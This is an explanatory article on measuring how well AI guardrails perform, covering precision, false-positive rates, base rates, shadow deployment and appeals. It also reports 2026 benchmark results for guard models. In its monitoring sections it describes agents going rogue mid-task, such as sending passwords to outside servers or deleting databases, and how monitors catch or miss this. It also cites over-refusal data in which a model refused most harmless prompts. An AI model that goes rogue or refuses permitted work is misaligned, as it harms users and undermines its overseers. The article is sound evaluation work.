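# Measuring guardrail performance: precision, intervention rates and recovery in deployed AI systems

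## What does a guardrail do, and what can be counted?

AI guardrails are mechanisms that block, change, reroute or escalate a deployed AI system's inputs, outputs or actions when they look unsafe. Some are outside the model, such as a classifier (usually a smaller model that scores text for danger) or a person who approves commands. Others are inside it, chiefly the tendency to refuse that a model acquires in training. *What are AI guardrails?* (Krantz and Jonker, 2025), an IBM explainer, also includes the cleaning of training data, but that happens before anyone makes a request and leaves no individual decisions to count.

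Operators of these systems want to know whether their guardrails stop the right things, how often a person has to step in, and what happens to the work after a block. To answer any of these questions, they first need to know where in the system a decision is made.

### From request to action

Suppose an assistant can answer questions and run commands on a company's computers. A network administrator asks it to write and run a script that lists the open ports on the office's own servers. Another user asks it to write and install a program that copies the saved passwords off a colleague's laptop. Only the second request is harmful, though the two use many of the same words.

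An input classifier checks both requests before the model answers. The AI company Anthropic runs such classifiers on every request to its Claude Fable models. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks also cover files, search results and stored memory, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. The classifier could easily block the administrator's request. *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's developer documentation for these blocks, warns that benign cybersecurity work can trigger the cyber category.

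If the input classifier lets a request through, the model may still refuse or give less than the user wanted. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes "a partial or high-level answer" in place of detail that could be unsafe. An output classifier then scores the answer, sometimes while the model is still writing it, and can cut it off.

Both users also want something run, which requires passing a permission gate, a check on an agent's action before it goes ahead. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user before it runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting in which a classifier decides whether to approve shell commands, web fetches and other actions with real potential for damage, while file reads and edits inside the project skip the classifier. The last point is human review, which may happen afterwards, from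 a log, or during the work. In auto mode, three denials in a row or twenty in total stop the agent and bring in the user.

The port scan helps the administrator only if it gets past every one of these points, whereas a stop at any one of them prevents the password theft. Adding a guardrail therefore tends to block both more harm and more harmless work.

### Flags, blocks and logs

A flag is a guardrail's judgement that an item is unsafe. A block is a flag that stops the item from going ahead as asked. Many flags don't block anything. In a shadow deployment, for instance, the operator runs a guardrail on live traffic and records its decisions without enforcing them. A guardrail can do six things with an item, and each requires a different follow-up in the log.

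| Action | What happens | Later outcome to record |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The item goes ahead unchanged | Any harm or complaint that follows |
| Warn | The item goes ahead with a caution attached | Whether the user or agent changed course |
| Rewrite | The system removes or generalises the unsafe part | Whether the remainder was safe and still useful |
| Fall back | A less capable model takes the request | Which model answered, or whether it refused too |
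| Block | The item does not go ahead | Whether the user rephrased, appealed or left |
| Escalate | A person decides | The decision and the time it took |

Every entry also needs the action, the version of the policy in force, the guardrail's score, and the threshold above which the guardrail acts. The score separates borderline cases from flagrant ones, and the policy version helps show whether a jump in blocks came from new rules or new users. The log should include "allow" entries, even though they look uneventful, because any harm the guardrail missed is among them.

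Outsiders rarely get all of this. When a classifier declines a request, Anthropic returns a policy category and an explanation, either of which can be empty. If fallback is switched on, it also returns a record of each model's attempt. The refusal details contain no score, threshold or policy version. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared 19 guardrail models in *POLY-GUARD* and found that many commercial guardrail services expose no scores, so they had only yes-or-no decisions to work from. Sometimes users can't even see the action. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic, after complaints from AI researchers, would make Fable 5's safeguard against helping to develop rival AI models visible to users. Until then, the people it affected had no good way to count how often it fired.

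### The two-by-two table

Suppose an operator logs 10,000 requests and reviewers later label every one of them. They find 100 unsafe requests, of which the guardrail flagged 90. Among the 9,900 harmless ones it flagged 198. (The numbers are invented, and chosen for easy arithmetic.)

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe** | 90 (true positives, TP) | 10 (false negatives, FN) | 100 |
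| **Harmless** | 198 (false positives, FP) | 9,702 (true negatives, TN) | 9,900 |
| **Total** | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

All the basic measures come from these cells.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety precision | Share of flagged items that were in fact unsafe | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | 90 ÷ 288 = 31% |
| Recall | Share of unsafe items that the guardrail flags | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | 90 ÷ 100 = 90% |
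| Miss rate | Share of unsafe items that it fails to flag | FN ÷ (TP + FN) | 10 ÷ 100 = 10% |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless items that it flags | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | 198 ÷ 9,900 = 2% |
| Prevalence | Share of all items that are unsafe | (TP + FN) ÷ all | 100 ÷ 10,000 = 1% |
| Flag rate | Share of all items that it flags | (TP + FP) ÷ all | 288 ÷ 10,000 = 2.9% |

"Safety precision" is not a standard term. Statisticians call the quantity precision, and *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) calls it "risk precision". Precision is easy to confuse with the false-positive rate. The same 198 wrongly flagged requests make up 2% of the harmless requests and 69% of the flags. These percentages differ so much because unsafe requests are rare.

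Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is a poor substitute for any of these. Here it is 97.9%, while a guardrail that never flagged anything would score 99%. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* warns that when most records carry no risk, correct negatives keep accuracy high however much the guardrail misses. The chip maker NVIDIA nonetheless offers a single "policy compliance rate" as its headline measure, which its *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* likens to accuracy. A team cannot tell from that number alone whether its remaining failures are missed violations or needless refusals.

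The names of these measures vary between papers more than the calculations do, so it is safer to check the numerator and denominator than to rely on the name. Recall is called the "Defense Success Rate" in *EOPSA* (2026) and the "Correct Refusal Rate" in *SafeCoT* (2025), both of which are about training models to refuse the right things. *DreamGuard* (2026), which presents a guardrail for agents, uses "Safety Rate" for recall counted over whole runs. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of people and agents working together, uses the same term for whether the final state of the task breaks any safety rule.

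The table can describe one guardrail or the whole stack, and the counts differ between the two. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tests a filter called Jev wrapped around a model and counts a prompt as "not answered" whether the model refused it or the filter blocked it. This count captures what matters to the user, but it doesn't separate the filter's effect from the model's. OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool* instead uses test examples labeled with every guardrail that should fire on them, and its documentation recommends evaluating one stage at a time.

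### Unsafe under which policy, and according to whom?

Which row of the table a request falls in depends on the request itself, the written policy, and how some person or model applied that policy.

Whether a flag counts as a false positive depends on the policy, as Anthropic's biology safeguards show. The classifier follows a set of rules, which the company calls a constitution, that separates restricted from allowed content, and a false positive is a flag on allowed content. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that rewriting those rules and retraining the classifier cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Research that could serve either medicine or weapons remains restricted. If an honest vaccine researcher asks about growing a pathogen and the classifier flags the question, the flag is correct under this policy, though many biologists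 would presumably count it as a mistake.

Policies also differ between settings. Kang and colleagues drew their test cases from more than 150 policy documents across eight domains, partly because a category such as "privacy violation" means different things on social media and in a personnel department.

Labellers disagree even when they share a policy, and they disagree more when the policy has little detail. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) had five language models label responses about drugs and weapons as safe or unsafe, and every pair of models conflicted on 10–20% of them. They distinguish three causes of disagreement, which are misunderstanding the task, vague policies and differences in values. In a set of conversations with human ratings, some raters marked a reply unsafe because the user had said something harmful,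 although the task was to rate only the reply, a mistake that calls for better instructions. Others objected when the model changed the subject instead of refusing, and the policy left unclear whether that was acceptable.

Published figures for agreement between raters range from good to rather poor. In *CourtGuard* (2026), three people applied one published policy to nine sets of attack prompts and model responses. Their average Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) was 0.786, but it fell to 0.475 on the hardest set. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports 71–77% agreement between clinicians rating replies to distressed users. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three models from different companies agreed on 20,133 of 32,460 samples, or 62%. The models had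 to match on the category of harm as well as on safe or unsafe, so this figure overstates their disagreement about whether a sample was safe.

In the example of 10,000 requests, if labellers dispute 29 of the 288 flagged items, about a tenth, precision could be as low as 21% or as high as 41%, depending on how the disputes are resolved. Recall is even more sensitive to labelling. If a stricter reviewer judged 1% of the 9,702 unflagged requests labelled harmless to be unsafe, that would add 97 misses and lower recall from 90% to 46% without any change in the guardrail.

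One remedy is to put disputed items in a separate class. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language safety benchmark, does this and excludes them from its safe and unsafe rates. This makes the rates steadier, but they then cover only the cases that could be judged, so reports also need to give the number of disputed items.

### Per request, action, session or user

A figure cannot be interpreted without its unit. The usual units are the request (one message to the system), the action (one command or tool call by an agent), the session (a whole conversation or task) and the user, normally over a fixed period. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01% of messages did, a sevenfold difference for the same traffic.

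For agents the gap can be much wider. Anthropic measured a false-positive rate of 0.4% for auto mode on 10,000 real tool calls. If errors were independent, a harmless session with 100 such calls would have a 33% chance of at least one wrongful block (1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰). Real errors probably cluster in certain kinds of work, which would make the share of affected sessions smaller, but still far above 0.4%. *DreamGuard* scores whole runs instead of single steps, and counts a run as flagged if any step in it is flagged. This rule also inflates recall, because an unsafe run counts as caught if the guardrail intervenes at any point before the end, even if the damage came earlier.

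Counting refusals can understate how many answers come from a fallback model. Once a conversation has fallen back, Anthropic may send its later turns straight to the weaker model for about an hour. Those turns involve no refusals, so a log could show one refusal and twenty answers from a model the user did not choose.

An intervention rate should be reported with the source of the traffic as well as the unit counted. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on deeplearning.ai, reports that fallback rates for Fable 5 varied widely between benchmarks and reached 100% on one of them, ProgramBench, so no single benchmark's rate can be treated as the model's overall fallback rate.

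Human intervention rate is the number of times people stop, correct or take over from a system, divided by a stated unit of use. This term, too, has several meanings. Anthropic counts interventions per session, and reported that they fell from 5.4 to 3.3 in its own staff's use of Claude Code between August and December 2025. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) uses the term for the percentage of trials in which a person had to do anything after the initial request, including routine approvals, while *HAS-Bench* uses it for the share of steps that people took.

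Recovery quality means how safely, usefully and honestly a system continues after a block or a failure. This is not a standard term either, and existing measures cover only parts of it. *HAS-Bench* has a "rescue rate", the fraction of tasks that failed when an agent worked alone but succeeded once a person joined in. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, looked at repeat contacts and customer ratings after a human worker took over, though a customer can give a high rating without learning what the system got wrong.

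## Of everything a guardrail flags, how much deserved it?

In the example of 10,000 requests, 1% were unsafe and 31% of the flags were correct. Unsafe requests are often much rarer than that, and as they get rarer, precision falls even if the guardrail stays the same.

### Why rare harm produces so many false alarms

Correct flags all come from unsafe traffic. Their share of total traffic is the prevalence multiplied by recall. Wrong flags all come from harmless traffic, and their share is the harmless fraction multiplied by the false-positive rate. Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags:

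precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

Or, writing r for recall, f for the false-positive rate and π for prevalence:

precision = rπ ÷ (rπ + f(1 − π))

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 requests a day and 100 of them, or one in 10,000, are unsafe. OpenAI estimated that the same proportion of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A guardrail with 95% recall catches 95 of the 100 unsafe requests. If its false-positive rate is 0.5%, it also flags about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless requests, so only about 2% of its flags are correct. The table shows this case and three others, all with 95% recall and rounded counts.

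| Unsafe requests per million | False-positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% | 95 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 95 | 500 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 950 | 5,000 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 950 | 500 | 66% |

A tenfold increase in unsafe requests raises precision as much as a tenfold cut in the false-positive rate. Better recall hardly raises it here. With 100 unsafe requests and a false-positive rate of 0.05%, even a guardrail that caught all 100 would have a precision of only 17%. A team that treated the guardrail's 595 flags as a count of attacks would overestimate the number of attacks about sixfold.

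Working with odds can make it easier to see how accurate a guardrail needs to be. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) applies this approach to the tools that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit a violent offence before trial. The likelihood ratio is recall divided by the false-positive rate. Multiplying it by the odds that a random item is unsafe gives the odds that a flagged item is unsafe. For half the flags to be correct, the ratio must be at least (1 − π) ÷ π, where π is the share of items that are unsafe. That is 99 when 1% of items are unsafe, and 9,999 when one in 10,000 is. The guardrail with a false-positive rate of 0.05% has a ratio of 1,900. To reach 50% precision at the same recall when one item in 10,000 is unsafe, it could flag no more than about one harmless request in 10,500.

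Pollanen also proves that recalibration does not help. Recalibrating means rescaling the scores so that a score of 0.8, for example, corresponds to an 80% chance of harm. This leaves the items in the same order, so thresholds can separate harmful items from harmless ones only as well as before. Raising the threshold can increase precision but usually lowers recall. A guardrail that flags only a few blatant requests has near-perfect precision but misses almost all the harmful ones, which is why *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, advises reading precision together with recall.

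Psychologists call the mistake of ignoring prevalence the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies the idea to software that watches computer networks for break-ins. In its hypothetical example, a small installation produces 1,000,000 audit records a day, and two intrusions leave traces in ten records each. If a detector caught all 20 of those records and wrongly flagged one in every 100,000 harmless ones, about two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in every 1,000, about 2% would be real.

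Axelsson concluded that false alarms, more than missed intrusions, limit how useful such a detector can be. Axelsson also predicted that a security officer would soon learn to ignore every alarm if precision was low, even when there were few enough to investigate them all. Axelsson didn't measure this effect, but cited security lore that the time to get around an alarm system is during the day, when the staff are used to false alarms. Low precision can still be acceptable if a miss would be catastrophic and checking a flag takes little effort.

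### From benchmark to live traffic

Benchmarks for guardrails usually contain a far larger share of harmful content than live traffic does. Kang and colleagues balanced theirs by writing a safe counterpart for each unsafe example. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) used two common English test sets. It reports that 65% of the prompts in AegisSafetyTest were harmful, compared with 13% in ToxicChat, which consists of real conversations with an online demo.

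In a test on 1,000 unsafe and 1,000 harmless requests, the guardrail with 95% recall and a 0.5% false-positive rate flags 950 of the unsafe requests and 5 of the harmless ones.

| | Half-harmful benchmark | One unsafe request in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 99.5% | 2% |
| Accuracy | 97% | 99.5% |
| F1 | 0.97 | 0.04 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it falls sharply along with precision. Accuracy rises because it now mostly reflects harmless requests.

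Recall and the false-positive rate can carry over from the benchmark because neither depends on the mix of safe and unsafe items. The same is true of the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) credits Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) with showing that summaries based on precision depend on prevalence in a way that summaries of the ROC curve do not. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests tools for spotting fabricated citations, concludes that a benchmark's ranking of the tools holds at any prevalence, but its precision figures do not. If 2% of citations were fake, 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flagged would be false alarms.

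This holds only if the ranking uses the ratio of recall to the false-positive rate. Rankings by F1 can reverse when the share of harmful traffic changes. Suppose guardrail A has 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, while the more cautious guardrail B has 80% recall and a 0.5% false-positive rate. On a test where half the items are harmful, A has the higher F1, 0.95 against 0.89. When only 1% of traffic is harmful, B has the higher F1, 0.70 against 0.28. A buyer who chose by F1 on the benchmark would get the guardrail with the lower F1 in deployment.

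Evaluators can take recall and the false-positive rate from a benchmark and recompute precision at a realistic prevalence. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict from an agent's early steps that it will end up doing something unethical, does this assuming that 8% of runs are unethical. Gemma3-27B had an average F1 of 0.84 on the balanced set, but its precision at 8% prevalence was 35%. GPT-5.4 reached 100% precision but missed 31% of the unethical runs. None of the seven models in this comparison combined a miss rate of at most 25% with a precision of at least 70%. The 8% is a proxy taken from studies of how often users send malicious queries, which *PreAct-Bench* acknowledges is not the rate at which models misbehave.

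Recomputing also requires a well-measured false-positive rate, which small benchmarks can't provide. If a guardrail flags none of 1,000 harmless test items, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). With one unsafe request in 10,000 and 95% recall, a rate of 0.3% would mean a precision of 3%, so 97% of the guardrail's flags would be wrong.

A half-harmful benchmark overstates precision by containing too many harmful items, but it may also understate precision because its harmless items are too tricky. Benchmark designers pick hard cases, which tend to produce more errors than everyday requests do. Kang and colleagues' safe examples, for instance, keep the topic of the unsafe ones and change only the intent. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that error rates on its deliberately difficult tests "are not representative of average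 production traffic." The formula easily corrects for prevalence, but correcting for difficulty requires a test on ordinary traffic.

### When a correct alert comes too late

In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) studied both problems in coding agents, as well as timing. They had language models write step-by-step records of agents at work, modelled on 127 kinds of security incident. In a "rogue" run, the agent departs from its task at a known step, for example by sending passwords to an outside server. Each guardrail received one proposed action at a time, without access to later ones. The main test used 108 rogue runs and 108 clean runs, built from incidents not used to develop the guardrails.

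The clearest contrast among the guardrails is between GPT-4.1-mini, a language model acting as a judge, and a tool that matched each step against 847 text patterns associated with security problems.

| | Language-model judge | Pattern matcher |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95.4% | 86.1% |
| False-positive rate | 5.6% | 77.8% |
| Precision if half the runs are rogue | 94% | 53% |
| Precision if 8.1% are rogue | 0.60 | 0.089 |
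| Early-intervention rate | 0.89 | 0.23 |

Felicia and colleagues projected precision for a setting where 8.1% of runs go rogue, the share in a larger collection of theirs. They call this rate conservative because other benchmarks report higher failure rates, but those benchmarks are designed to provoke failures. If one real run in 1,000 went rogue, the judge's precision would be under 2%.

Even at a base rate of 8.1%, the precision estimate of 0.60 is uncertain. The judge's false-positive rate is based on 6 wrong flags in 108 clean runs, with a 95% interval of about 2.6% to 11.6%. With recall held fixed, precision could be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.77. On a larger set of 1,278 runs, the same judge had a false-positive rate of 36.4% and recall of only 62%, which would put precision at about 0.13. Felicia and colleagues prefer the smaller set because the clean runs in the larger one came from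 templates used to develop the detection patterns. They argue that this made those runs too easy for the pattern matcher and too hard for the judge. The claim about the pattern matcher is more convincing, as it isn't obvious why familiar templates should make a language model's job harder. The judge's advantage over the pattern matcher on new incidents is large, but its precision in a real deployment could be well below 0.60.

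The early-intervention rate is the share of detected rogue runs in which the guardrail's first alert comes at the violation or within three steps after it. Picking a step at random would score 0.24, so the pattern matcher's 0.23 is no better than chance. On average it fired five steps before the violation, usually because harmless code resembled a pattern. When the run later turned rogue, that false alarm was counted as a correct detection in the count by run.

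Late alerts get the same undeserved credit. On the larger set, the judge's first alert came within three steps of the violation's start in 59% of the rogue runs it detected, and within ten steps in 91%. In roughly a third of them, the alert came four to ten steps after the start. If the agent was deleting a production database, the data would already be gone. Even three steps may be too generous in that case, because only an alert before the deletion helps.

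When 8.1% of runs are rogue, about 60 of every 100 runs the judge flags are rogue, and the alert comes within the three-step window in about 53 of those. Of every 100 runs the pattern matcher flags, about 9 are rogue, and the alert comes within the window in about 2.

### Labelling a random sample of flags

An operator with a live system can estimate precision from its own log instead of projecting it from a benchmark. It draws a random sample of flags, has people label them under the policy in force, and calculates the share that were correct. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes this method for posts that the company removes from Facebook and Instagram. Two people may label the same item, with a third to settle disagreements, and Meta reports the result as a range with 95% confidence.

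If p is the share of correct flags in a sample of n, the usual approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Suppose reviewers label 400 flags and find 64 correct. Precision is 16%, with a confidence interval from about 12% to 20%. Halving the interval's width would take 1,600 labels in total. The Wilson interval, a variant that stays between 0% and 100%, is safer for small samples or when precision is close to either limit. With 4 correct flags out of 25, it runs from 6% to 35%, which is too wide to distinguish a poor guardrail from a mediocre one.

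The interval accounts only for random sampling error. If reviewers wrongly call 5% of the harmless items unsafe, they will measure a true precision of 16% as about 20%, however many items they label. Reviewers may also tend to agree with the guardrail's score if they can see it, so it is better to hide it. Repeated flags from one user can make the interval too narrow. If someone's script triggers 200 flags in an afternoon, those are closer to one observation than to 200, so evaluators should sample by user or session, or widen the interval.

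A single overall figure can also mislead when the guardrail covers several kinds of harm. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) hand-checked 323 decisions by a classifier that sorts AI security incidents into categories, and found that precision ranged from 13% to 93% across categories. Meta measures precision separately for each kind of harm for this reason, according to its *False Positive Volume* (2025). Meta removes hundreds of millions of pieces of spam from Facebook in a quarter but fewer than 10 million posts for violence and incitement, so its overall precision mostly reflects its precision on spam.

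To combine the categories, an operator has to weight each category's precision by its number of flags. Suppose 95% of 9,000 spam flags and 50% of 1,000 violence flags are correct. Overall precision is then 90.5%. If the operator labelled 200 flags from each category and pooled the results without weighting, the estimate would be 72.5%.

Meta has published some of the few precision figures available for a very large deployed system. According to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so roughly one removal in eleven or twelve was a mistake. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that the company had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. The two results are compatible because the first is based on mistakes as a share of removals and the second on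 mistakes as a share of everything people posted. Meta's precision figures cover only removals. If human reviewers discard some bad flags before removal, precision for the automated flags alone would be lower.

While labelling, reviewers can record why each wrong flag happened, which can suggest how to reduce false positives in a way that a precision figure alone cannot. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) did something similar for a guardrail that reads a model's answers as they appear. Some false alarms were answers close to the edge of the policy, such as a defensive explanation of a software exploit. Others came from a stray word, like "coke" for the drink. In a third group, the flag was triggered mostly by the user's question rather than the answer. Further training on examples built around these errors cut false positives by 38%.

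Labelled flags cannot reveal what the guardrail missed. That takes a sample of the traffic it let through.

### Appeals and complaints are a biased sample

Appeals can't replace labelling as a measure of how many flags were deserved, even though they are free and labelling costs money, because few users appeal. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. Users appealed about 3.5% of bans, and Anthropic reversed about 10.6% of the appealed bans, or about 0.4% of all bans.

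If every ban that nobody appealed was correct, precision was 99.6%. If the appealed bans were typical of the rest, it was about 89%. Neither assumption has good support, and the true figure could fall outside this range. People with a legitimate grievance have more reason to appeal, which would make unappealed bans correct more often than appealed ones. But plenty of wrongly banned people may give up, open another account or never learn that they can appeal, while some who broke the rules will appeal anyway. Anthropic also decides the appeals itself, and a reviewer who repeats the original mistake will uphold the ban.

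Small differences in who complains can make the estimate much too high or much too low. The service described earlier has 95 correct and 500 wrong flags a day, so its precision is 16%. If 10% of wrongly flagged users and 2% of correctly flagged users complain, precision estimated from complaints will be about 4%. If most honest users rephrase instead, so that only 1% of them complain, while 10% of the people with harmful requests do, the estimate will be 66%.

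You can't calculate the rate from complaints, but they are still useful for finding kinds of mistake nobody had thought of. A cluster of complaints from nurses, for example, is a good reason to label more medical flags.

### When some flags matter more than others

Plain precision counts a correctly flagged insult the same as a correctly flagged plan for a bomb. If the flagged items differ greatly in harm, an operator can give each one a weight:

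severity-weighted precision = total weight of correct flags ÷ total weight of all flags

The weight on a correct flag represents the harm the unsafe item could have done, and the weight on a wrong flag represents the harm of interfering with a legitimate request.

*First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark of medical advice from AI systems, scores a model's recommendations using weights of 1 for mild harm, 8 for moderate harm and 24 for severe harm. We can use the same weights to compare two guardrails that each flag 100 requests, assuming that every wrong flag is a mild nuisance with a weight of 1.

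| | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Plain precision | Severity-weighted precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail C | 40, all mild | 60 | 40% | 40 ÷ 100 = 40% |
| Guardrail D | 10, all severe | 90 | 10% | 240 ÷ 330 = 73% |

C's plain precision is four times D's, but D is clearly better when harms are weighted by severity. The two tie when a severe harm counts six times as much as a mild one, and D scores higher at any ratio above that.

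Wrong flags can be severe too. If five of D's 90 wrong flags had blocked people asking for help in a medical emergency, and each of those five had a weight of 24, D's weighted precision would fall to 54%. Treating every false alarm as minor favors guardrails that block a lot.

The result depends largely on the choice of weights, and no choice is neutral. *First, do NOHARM* picked 1:8:24 by searching for weights that kept its ranking of models stable. That is sensible for a benchmark, but it doesn't show that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. An operator should fix its weights before looking at the results and publish them with the unweighted counts, so that readers who disagree can recalculate the result with their own weights.

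## How often are harmless requests blocked?

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that a guardrail blocks. Unlike precision, it doesn't depend on how much of the traffic is harmful. Evaluators can estimate it by running the guardrail on a test set of known harmless requests, or by looking at how much live traffic it flags. The best-known test sets are much harder than ordinary use, while live traffic reflects ordinary use but is unlabelled.

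### Prompts that only sound dangerous

XSTest and OR-Bench are the usual test sets for over-refusal. XSTest has 250 safe prompts with words or topics that people associate with harm. A typical example is a question about how to "kill" a frozen computer program. OR-Bench is a larger set of automatically generated prompts that seem toxic but are harmless.

These sets are good at exposing a guardrail that reacts to words or topics instead of intent. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, to refuse requests for political manipulation. In the most cautious version, the average rate of unsafe answers on three broader safety benchmarks fell from 26% to 0.14%, but the refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts rose from 2% to 74%.

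López-Ávila and colleagues also tested pairs of prompts on the same topic, one harmful and one benign. Adding such pairs to the training data cut refusals of the benign prompts from 33% to 4%, while refusals of the harmful ones fell from 92% to 88%. Pairs like these are more informative than XSTest's safe prompts alone, because they also show how much refusals of harmful prompts fall when over-refusal drops.

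A score on a hard test set is not an estimate of the live false-positive rate. Suppose 1% of harmless traffic resembles XSTest, and a guardrail flags 10% of those requests and 0.02% of the rest. Its live false-positive rate is then

0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 0.02% = 0.12%

An over-refusal rate of 10% in testing can therefore correspond to a live rate about eighty times lower. Converting one rate to the other requires knowing what share of real requests looks dangerous, which differs between a homework helper and a tool for security engineers.

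With only 250 safe prompts, XSTest is also too small to measure low refusal rates precisely. A score of 2% means five refusals, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.9% to 4.6%.

### Reading the false-positive rate off live traffic

Live traffic has no labels, but the flag rate alone can pin down the false-positive rate surprisingly well when unsafe requests are rare. With r for recall, f for the false-positive rate and π for prevalence, as before,

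flag rate = rπ + f(1 − π)

As long as the guardrail flags unsafe requests at a higher rate than harmless ones, f cannot exceed the flag rate. That gives a ceiling with no labelling at all. The floor comes from assuming that the guardrail caught every unsafe request, so that as many flags as possible were correct:

(flag rate − π) ÷ (1 − π) ≤ f ≤ flag rate

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, 100 of them unsafe, and its guardrail flags 5,000. At most 100 of those flags can be correct, so the guardrail wrongly flags between 4,900 and 5,000 harmless requests. Its false-positive rate is between 0.49% and 0.50%, regardless of its recall.

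The range is much wider when flags are nearly as rare as unsafe requests. With 150 flags instead of 5,000, the number of wrong ones could be anywhere from 50 to 150. Labelling a sample of flags fixes this, since

f = flag rate × (1 − precision) ÷ (1 − π)

If reviewers find that 40% of the 150 flags are correct, the other 90 are wrong, and the false-positive rate is about 0.009%.

The width of the range also depends on the policy, since one that restricts all of virology counts far more requests as unsafe than one that restricts only weapons work. The flag rate is still an upper limit on the false-positive rate, but the false-positive rate may be much lower.

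Blocking requests also changes what users send. A blocked user may rephrase four times and produce five flags from one question. Another may give up and leave, which lowers the flag rate without improving the guardrail.

### Shadow deployment

An operator can avoid these effects by testing a new guardrail in shadow mode before enforcing it. The system sends the guardrail a copy of each live request and stores its score and decision. Users still get the existing system's answer, so the test doesn't cause them to lose answers or rephrase requests. Reviewers then label a random sample of the requests the new guardrail flagged.

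Storing the scores also lets the operator work out the flag rate at every possible threshold from the same traffic. If the flags were independent, 500 flags in a million requests would put the flag rate at 0.05%, give or take about 9% of that value.

Reviewers can only label traffic that the operator has kept. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, it said it would keep all traffic on both models for 30 days, partly to help it identify and reduce false positives. A company that deletes requests immediately has to sample and label them as they arrive.

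A guardrail in shadow mode doesn't protect anyone, so an operator shouldn't release a dangerous model with no other protection. The new guardrail usually runs behind an older one that still blocks requests. Some of the evidence is then missing, because when the older guardrail stops a request before the model answers, a new output classifier has no answer to score.

A guardrail in shadow mode flags an agent's actions without blocking them, so it may fire ten times during a run that a real block would have stopped at the first flag. To estimate how many runs the guardrail would interrupt, operators should count the runs with at least one flag rather than the total number of flags.

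### How guard models did in 2026

*TRACE* compared 18 guard models on 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, 43% of them safe. The safe prompts came from WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations, and had been labelled safe by WildChat's creators. They are therefore closer to ordinary use than XSTest's prompts.

Even so, the error rates were high. PolyGuard-8B had the best balance on prompts, wrongly flagging 9.1% of safe ones and missing 9.6% of unsafe ones. At that false-positive rate, a service with a million harmless requests a day would wrongly flag 91,000 of them. YuFeng-XGuard-8B had the best balance on the models' final answers, wrongly flagging 14.8% of safe ones and missing 10.6% of unsafe ones.

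Most of the other models made far more errors of one kind than the other. Google's ShieldGemma models and Meta's LlamaGuard-2 flagged far too much, while LlamaGuard-4, WildGuard and OpenAI's GPTSafeGuard, among others, missed far more than they wrongly flagged. GPTSafeGuard's false alarms included a general overview of investment products, which it classified as unqualified financial advice. *TRACE* includes bad advice on finance, medicine and law among its nine risk categories, and with such a broad policy, a guardrail has many chances to misjudge everyday questions.

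Fewer papers test the same models on both hard prompts and more ordinary ones. *PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for its own guardrail, also called PGuard, and for several competitors. PGuard reads the internal activity of the model it protects, which avoids running a second large model. The table shows the share of user requests that each guardrail flagged in four sets that are supposed to be harmless.

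| Guardrail | XSTest | OR-Bench | Alpaca | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 1.1% | 8.6% | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 7.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 10.3% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B | 3.8% | 8.7% | 0.6% | 15.0% |
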